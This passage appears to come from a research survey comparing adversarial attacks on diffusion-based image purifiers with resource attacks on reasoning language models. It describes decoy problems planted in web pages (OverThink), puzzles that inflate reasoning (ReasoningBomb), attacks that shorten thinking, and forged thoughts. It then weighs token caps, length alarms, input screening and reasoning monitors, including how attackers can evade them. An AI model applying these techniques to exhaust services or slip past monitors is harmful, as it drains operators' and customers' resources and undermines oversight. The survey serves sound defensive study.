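As with reasoning models, an attacker who can retry needs only one success, so averaging over 50 runs can also understate the danger. If the system labels an attacked image correctly on 80% of runs, a majority vote would nearly always be right, but there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten submissions would get a wrong label. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) both argue for counting resubmissions for this reason. Whether the average or the worst run matters more depends on whether the defender can average over many runs and limit retries.

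Kassis and colleagues also argue that gradient-based attacks on the whole system mostly target the diffusion model, not the classifier, so the purifier produces images that suit the attacker. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) finds that purifiers rely on randomness to avoid effective attacks and "lack the ability to purify adversarial perturbations".

*DiffBreak* also introduced an attack that makes smooth, broad changes to an image instead of faint, pixel-level ones. These changes look more natural, so a purifier tends to leave them in. *TARO* (2026) found that this attack reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% robust accuracy, while TARO's own purifier stayed substantially more robust. The attack limits how different the image looks, not how much each pixel changes, so the 0.0% is not comparable with the figures for the 8/255 limit.

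Keeping the purifier secret may not help much either. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed attacks on one diffusion purifier and tested them on other purifiers, including simple filters and image compression. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average with a perturbation limit of only 4/255. All the systems shared a classifier, which may have made transfer easier. Decoy problems also transferred between reasoning models, so in both fields an attacker can develop attacks on a public system.

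Purifiers have since spread to AI agents that operate computers by looking at the screen. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested such purifiers with exact gradients through every cleaning step. Running the attack for longer on 20 shopping pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points and a second purifier's by a further 2.5, so even a careful test can overstate robustness if it stops too soon.

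### How close the parallel is

Attacks on purifiers and attacks on reasoning models both target the computation that is supposed to protect the final decision. Both also expose a weakness in how defenses are tested. DiffPure looked strong against attackers who ignored the cleaning or miscalculated its effect, just as more reasoning looks strong against attackers who ignore the thinking budget.

A decoy problem is probably the closest counterpart to DiffAttack. In both cases the system does plenty of work, but its intermediate results no longer serve the original task. Disturbing this work is not enough to control the outcome, though. Räber and colleagues attacked image-compression defences by distorting the reconstructed picture as much as possible, regardless of the label. This worked less well than attacks that took account of both the compression and the classifier. Similarly, OverThink's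 decoys left most answers correct.

There are four important differences:

- **Who sets the amount of work.** The defender fixes a standard purifier's steps in advance, so an attacker can spoil them but cannot remove or add any. A purifier therefore has no equivalent of the think-less attack.
- **What the attacker can calculate.** Images change continuously, so an attacker with the purifier's parameters can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the result. Reasoning tokens are separate choices, and gradients do not pass through them in the same way. In the soft-token attack, Zaremba and colleagues had to treat sampled reasoning as fixed text.
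- **What the attacker can change.** Most tests of purifiers limit each pixel to a tiny change. A person attacking a language model can usually write whatever they like.
- **What the steps do.** A purifier makes a picture look natural without knowing the question. A reasoning model can notice that something is wrong and return to its instructions, as the models in von Recum and colleagues' study often did.

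Without exact gradients, reasoning models are harder to attack, but researchers also cannot run the kind of test that showed how weak DiffPure was. Published attack success rates for reasoning models could therefore be too low, and researchers would have trouble finding out by how much.

Some newer purifiers are closer to reasoning models because they adjust their processing to the input. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses a detector to adjust the cleaning of each recording. An attacker who fooled this detector might get weaker cleaning without defeating the purifier. According to the paper, the computation needed for a realistic test grows quickly because every random sample requires a full run of the system.

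### Earlier attacks on the amount of computation

Attacks on the length of reasoning have closer precedents in work on making neural networks use more time and energy. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) traces this work to sponge examples, which Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2021. These are inputs that make a network use as much energy or time as possible. For example, some chips save energy by skipping calculations that involve zeros, so a sponge image leaves fewer zeros inside the network. In one demonstration, sponge text made Microsoft's Azure translation service respond 6,000 times more slowly.

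Later attacks target networks that adjust how much computation they do. A network with early exits has extra classifiers partway through and stops at the first one that is confident enough. DeepSloth alters an image so that the network runs to the end. ILFO similarly targets networks that skip layers on easy inputs, making them run as many layers as possible. EfficFrog instead poisons the training data, much like the backdoors that lengthen reasoning.

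Attackers can also slow down neural differential equation models, which replace a stack of layers with an equation that a numerical solver works through in steps. The solver takes large steps where the solution is smooth and small ones where it changes quickly. The AntiNODE attack alters the input so that the solver must take smaller steps, and therefore more of them. One of the defences that Croce and colleagues tested contains such a layer, so a defence can also be a target for slowdown.

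The nearest precedents are attacks on models that generate text. Researchers have attacked translation, image-captioning and speech-recognition models by delaying the marker that ends the output, so that the models produce as many tokens as possible. Si and colleagues' optimised suffixes for reasoning models use the same principle.

| System | What determines the amount of computation | What the attacker changes | Upper limit |
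|---|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion purifier | The defender's fixed schedule | The content of each step | The same as normal |
| Network with early exits | The network's confidence on each input | Which exit it takes | The full network |
| Neural differential equation model | The solver's choice of step size | The number of steps | Any limit in the solver's software |
| Text generator | When the model ends its output | The number of tokens | The token cap |
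| Reasoning model | The effort setting and when the model ends its thinking | The number of tokens and what they are about | The token cap |

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes most slowdown attacks as "intermediate-work amplification", in which a small input creates a lot of work inside the system. As with OverThink, the requests can be few and of ordinary size, and the output can stay correct, so standard denial-of-service defences and accuracy checks may both miss the attack.

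The size of the possible damage carries over less well to reasoning models. An attack on early exits can only make the network run to its full depth, so it mostly removes a saving. A reasoning model may normally use a few hundred tokens and have a cap of tens of thousands, which gives the attacker much more room. Gu and colleagues note that object detectors compare candidate boxes with one another, so doubling the boxes can quadruple the computation, whereas the computation needed to generate text grows roughly in line with the number of tokens.

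The two surveys cover attacks that add computation, so they offer no real precedent for the think-less attack. An attacker could presumably make an early-exit network stop too soon and give a wrong label, but this would attack accuracy and make the system faster.

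## Limits and monitors on thinking

A fixed schedule limits how much work anyone can add to a standard purifier, but the operator of a reasoning model has to choose a limit and also deal with attackers who shorten the thinking. Operators can restrict the length of the thinking, watch for unusual lengths, screen the text the model reads, monitor the reasoning, or train the model to resist attacks. Zhang and colleagues' survey of resource attacks found that most methods for curbing long reasoning are designed to save money on ordinary requests, and few are meant to stop an attacker.

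### Caps

Gu and colleagues rank length controls by how strictly they limit reasoning. Asking for brevity in the prompt is the weakest, because the model may exceed the requested length and a malicious user can remove or change the request. Training can shorten a model's typical reasoning but sets no maximum. Only software that stops the model at a set number of tokens guarantees a limit. The software doesn't judge whether an input is hostile, so an attacker can't get past it by disguising the input, but it also cuts off honest requests that need more thinking than the limit allows.

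The OverThink results for o1 show how hard it is to choose a cap on reasoning tokens. On the FreshQA questions, the decoy raised o1's average from 570 reasoning tokens to 7,150. If the operator capped reasoning at 4,000 tokens, an attacked question could still use seven times the normal amount, and the cap would save a little less than half of the extra tokens. Limiting attacked questions to twice the normal amount would require a cap of 1,140, but o1 averaged 1,300 on the murder mysteries with no attack. Even the 4,000 cap would cut off many legitimate hard questions, since o1 averaged 6,259 tokens on olympiad problems and 20,588 on a Sudoku.

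A cap can also make the attack more harmful to the user. Without a cap, o1 answered 95% of the attacked FreshQA questions correctly, but a commercial service may return no answer if the model reaches the cap. If the application automatically retries, two capped attempts use 8,000 tokens, more than the attack would have used without a cap. Operators who host their own models can avoid this with budget forcing.

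Two studies tested thinking caps on ordinary tasks, with no attacker. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested small reasoning models on bidding in eBay auctions. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, they achieved 49% to 96% of the possible gain from reasoning, and the five models also tested with 4,096 tokens achieved 91% to 100%. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used 600 to 850 thinking tokens on a text-search task, whether its budget was 1,000 or 20,000 tokens. A generous cap therefore has almost no downside for ordinary users, but it also lets an attacker push the model's thinking up to that cap.

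Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, estimated how much computing time attacks can take up under a generous cap. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that make other models think for a long time. With prompts of up to 256 tokens, the attack produced an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens. They then simulated a service with a cap of 32,000 tokens on each response. Attack prompts made up 10% of the traffic but took 64.3% of the computing time, which implies that each one took about 16 times as long as an ordinary request. If a tighter cap limited each attack prompt to seven times the computing time of an ordinary request, the attacks would still take about 44% of the total.

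An attacker who knows about a cap can stay just below it and send more requests. Gu and colleagues warn that an input can stay within every local limit and still overload the system as a whole. For example, an agent limited to 4,000 tokens per call can use 200,000 over 50 calls. The operator therefore also needs a limit on each task, and on each account if users can start as many tasks as they like. Liu and colleagues assume that attackers will open several accounts to get around the account limit.

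The cap should cover the visible output as well as the reasoning, because some coding agents wrote extra programs to solve OverThink's decoys. Turning reasoning off doesn't guarantee short output. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 wrote 870,000 output tokens on one benchmark with reasoning off and 48,000 with it on, probably because the version without reasoning failed to stop or got into a loop.

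### Minimum lengths

A minimum length is the corresponding defence against think-less attacks. Only operators who host their own models can enforce one, again through budget forcing.

A minimum thinking length wastes tokens on easy questions. On SQuAD, o1 averaged 160 reasoning tokens and answered every question correctly, so a minimum of 1,000 would multiply its reasoning by more than six without improving its answers. Forcing a model to continue for too long can also lower its accuracy. An operator could reduce both problems by applying the minimum only before risky actions, such as sending a payment.

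A minimum thinking length controls how many tokens the model writes but not what they are about. An attacker could combine text that discourages checking with a decoy problem, so that the model meets the minimum by working on the decoy. The minimum also doesn't help if a router sends the question to a weaker model. The forced-length experiments by Wu, Xiang and colleagues come closest to testing this defence, but their attackers didn't adapt to the forced length.

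### Alarms for unusual length

Zaremba and colleagues point out that the think-less attack is "observable", because a monitor can flag unusually short reasoning. Acting on this alarm costs little, since the model has used few tokens and the operator can run the question again before anyone uses the answer. An alarm for long reasoning is less useful, because by the time it goes off the operator has already paid for most of the tokens. If the software counts tokens as the model writes them and stops the model at the threshold, the alarm works as a cap.

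Both alarms depend on knowing how long the thinking should be, which is difficult even for a single question. When Chen and colleagues repeated identical problems, the longest run used on average 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest. The largest ratio was 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, 2.9 for GPT-5.2 and 9.7 for GPT-5 Mini. If the usual length is the geometric mean of the two GPT-5 Mini runs behind that last ratio, the longer run was just over three times the usual length and the shorter run just under a third of it. An alarm set to flag anything above three times or below a third of the usual length would have flagged both runs, although no attacker was involved.

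In practice, the operator has often seen a question only once and must compare it with other questions, which vary much more. False alarms can then outnumber real ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 90 attacks and 999 honest requests, so only about one alarm in twelve is real.

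An attacker can also avoid detection by keeping changes in thinking length within the normal variation. In four open models, plain requests not to think shortened the thinking by 10% to 20%, which a length alarm would almost certainly miss.

Long reasoning is harder to judge because it can look careful. Zaremba and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often in the cases with the longest reasoning, but an operator who sees that a model spent 10,000 tokens on a suspicious document might conclude that it examined the document thoroughly. ReasoningBomb's prompts resemble legitimate hard problems, and the detectors in that study caught only 0.2% of them by examining the input, 1.3% by examining the output and 1.6% by examining both. These detectors mainly looked for suspicious text, so the results don't show how well a simple token count would have done.

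Alarms for unusually long reasoning would be more reliable if requests were grouped by the source the model reads. If 50 different questions all produce thousands of extra tokens after the model reads the same web page, this is unlikely to be chance. An attacker could respond by spreading decoys over many pages.

### Screening outside text

Kumar and colleagues tested three kinds of screening against their OverThink decoys. First, they tried the guardrail classifiers Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard, which look for jailbreaks and injected instructions. None flagged the attack, probably because a decoy is an ordinary mathematics problem that breaks no content rule. They also had GPT-4o remove everything irrelevant to the user's question, and separately had a model paraphrase the outside text. The table shows the results on puzzles based on long stories, and its last column scores how well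 the decoy was kept out of the answer.

| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Answer free of the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% | 100% |
| None | Generic | 3,710 | 100% | 100% |
| Guardrail classifiers | Generic | Same as no defence | Same as no defence | Same as no defence |
| Filtering | Generic | 3,030 | 0% | 0% |
| Filtering | Fitted to the text | 450 | 30% | 100% |
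| Paraphrasing | Generic | 250 | 50% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | Fitted to the text | 820 | 40% | 100% |

Filtering did badly in both cases. It apparently kept the generic decoy and removed the story, since the model still used 3,030 tokens and got every answer wrong. The generic decoys are worded as essential to the user's question, which may be why the filter kept them. The fitted decoys tie the problem to facts the model needs, so removing the decoy can remove the facts too. Filtering the fitted decoys brought the token count back to normal but halved the accuracy. (The paper's text gives 40% for this case, not 30%.) An attacker who expects a filter can therefore turn an attack on token use into an attack on accuracy.

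Paraphrasing worked better. It cut reasoning on the generic decoy to below the normal amount, and a fitted decoy increased reasoning by only about 50%. But the accuracy figures are all multiples of ten, which suggests a very small sample, and it is hard to see why an undefended attack would raise accuracy from 60% to 100%. The difference between 60% and 50% probably means little.

The results cover only pages with decoys, so they don't show how much either one harms ordinary answers. Both methods require an extra model call for every document, and paraphrasing would be unsuitable when exact wording matters, as in code or contracts.

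Earlier work cited by Zaremba and colleagues suggests that attackers may also find inputs that paraphrasing turns into the original attack. Attackers have also defeated input-cleaning defences in an image system described by Gu and colleagues. The system processes easy inputs on a small device and sends hard ones to the cloud, which an attacker can exploit to raise costs. When attackers took the defences into account, all twelve cleaning methods tested failed, and the system again sent at least 99.8% of the attacked inputs to the cloud.

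Operators can also delete thinking markers from outside text, which should block attacks that make the thinking look finished. This has little effect on ordinary users, but *I Think, Therefore I Attack* found it unreliable against forged thoughts, which can work without markers. Removing the markers sometimes only moved leaked data from the answer into the model's thinking. The paper recommends looking for text written in the style of the model's own reasoning, and testing the specific model in use, because models differ in which attacks work on them.

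### Monitoring the reasoning and trusting only the question

OverThink's decoys leave little trace in the answer, but the model's work on them appears in its reasoning. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose having a smaller model or a set of simple rules check the reasoning for manipulation. Such a monitor could tell whether 10,000 tokens went to the user's question or to an unrelated problem, even though the token count is the same. But it would use extra computation on every request. Most commercial customers can't see the full reasoning, so they would have to monitor a summary or rely on the developer's monitoring.

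An attacker might make the decoy look like part of the task, as the fitted decoys do. Kumar and colleagues also cite evidence that pressure in the prompt can make a model's reasoning more cryptic. They have not tested a monitor against their attack.

They also propose choosing the effort level before the model reads any untrusted text. If a program chooses the level after reading the whole input, an attacker can influence the choice, as the attacks on routers show. If the program reads only the user's question, a hostile web page can't influence the choice. In the o1 tests, choosing low effort instead of high roughly halved the reasoning on attacked questions, but the decoy still multiplied the normal amount by 14. The operator would therefore do better to set a hard cap on reasoning as well, also based on the question.

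Setting that cap accurately is difficult because the cost of a request is hard to predict from its text. Chen and colleagues found that using prompt length reduced the average error by only about 1% compared with always guessing the model's average cost. Using the cost of similar past questions reduced the error by 23%, but explained almost none of the variation in cost on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Liu and colleagues found a stronger signal inside the model. They trained a small network to predict the length of the reasoning from the model's internal state just after it had read the prompt. The predictions had a correlation with the real length of 0.75 on the model the network was trained on and 0.56 on others, and each took about 0.2 milliseconds. They used the network to train their attacker, but a company hosting a model could use a similar one to set caps. The company would have to run the network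 on the user's question alone to keep hostile text from influencing the prediction.

A cap based on the question works poorly when the difficulty lies in the outside text. "Fix the bugs in this project" is short and simple, but the work could be enormous, and the cap might stop the agent too early. It also doesn't protect against a user who writes the attack into the question, as ReasoningBomb's attackers do.

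### Training models to resist

Training could in principle make a model better at deciding when to stop reasoning. CoT-Valve, which Gu and colleagues describe, finds a direction in a model's parameters that controls the length of its reasoning. On grade-school mathematics, it cut the average length from 741 tokens to 225 and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2%. That result comes from ordinary questions, and Gu and colleagues say that methods of this kind still need testing against adaptive attacks such as OverThink and ReasoningBomb. A model trained to stop sooner might also check its answers less, which would help an attacker who wants it to think less.

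Wang and colleagues, whose attack searches for problems with broken logic, suggest penalising redundant reasoning during training. They also suggest training on problems with missing or contradictory premises, so that models learn to say that a question has no answer or ask for clarification. These changes address the weakness that their attack exploits, but they have not tested them. Even if the changes worked, an attacker could switch to problems that have answers but take a long time to solve, such as Sudoku.

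There is more evidence on training models to ignore planted tasks. The fine-tuning by Zhang and colleagues restored much of Qwen3-8B's accuracy on attacked general-knowledge questions. But their result is an average over their own kinds of distractor, so an attacker who searched for new ones that work against the trained model might do better.

*Thought Purity* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to resist attacks that corrupt their chain of thought, including backdoors triggered from the prompt. The models learned to warn about harmful content and recover the right answer. On several question-answering tasks, they did significantly better than models given ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper's conclusion mentions no test against an attacker who knows about the training. The method targets corrupted reasoning in general, so the results don't show whether it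 would stop an attack that only shortens the thinking.

Such training can make a model less accurate, as an older experiment shows. The SlowBERT attack makes early-exit versions of BERT, a small language model, run through more layers than they need. Gu and colleagues report that fine-tuning on text with about 20% of the words swapped or replaced brought the average exit under attack from layer 11.49 back to between 6.1 and 6.4, no later than normal. However, accuracy on ordinary text fell by 8 to 18 percentage points.

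### Who pays

The cost of a successful attack depends on how the service charges and on whether the attacker is the user.

| Arrangement | Who pays for the extra tokens | What the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Flat-rate chatbot, attacker sends the prompts | The company running the chatbot | The subscription fee, or nothing on a free plan |
| Flat-rate chatbot, attacker plants a decoy in a web page | The company running the chatbot | The cost of making and placing the decoy |
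| Per-token service, attacker sends the prompts from their own account | The attacker | The full price of the tokens |
| Per-token service, attacker plants a decoy in a web page | The customer | The cost of making and placing the decoy |

Flat-rate subscriptions make direct attacks cheap for the attacker. ReasoningBomb's average of 19,263 reasoning tokens would cost about $0.27 at the $14 per million output tokens that Chen and colleagues list for GPT-5.2. A customer on a per-token plan would pay this for each prompt, while a subscriber paying, say, $20 a month would use more than $20 worth of tokens after about 75 prompts. The provider's real cost is probably below the list price, so its losses would begin later. Liu and colleagues note that these plans usually limit messages, not tokens, so a prompt that causes 20,000 tokens of thinking counts the same as a greeting.

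Per-token pricing removes the incentive for direct attacks but doesn't deter planted decoys. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, the generic decoy adds about $0.03 to each FreshQA answer, or $305 if a chatbot fetches the page 10,000 times. For comparison, *The Price of Thinking* (2026) found that explicitly requesting high effort added about $0.01 per call compared with leaving the setting out. The attacker edits the page once and pays nothing more, however often it is fetched. The provider earns revenue from the extra tokens unless it runs short of capacity, so the customer has a stronger reason to set limits.

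A flat-rate provider could protect itself by limiting tokens instead of messages. This would make direct attacks less damaging, but an honest user whose coding agent reads a planted decoy would then use up their own allowance.
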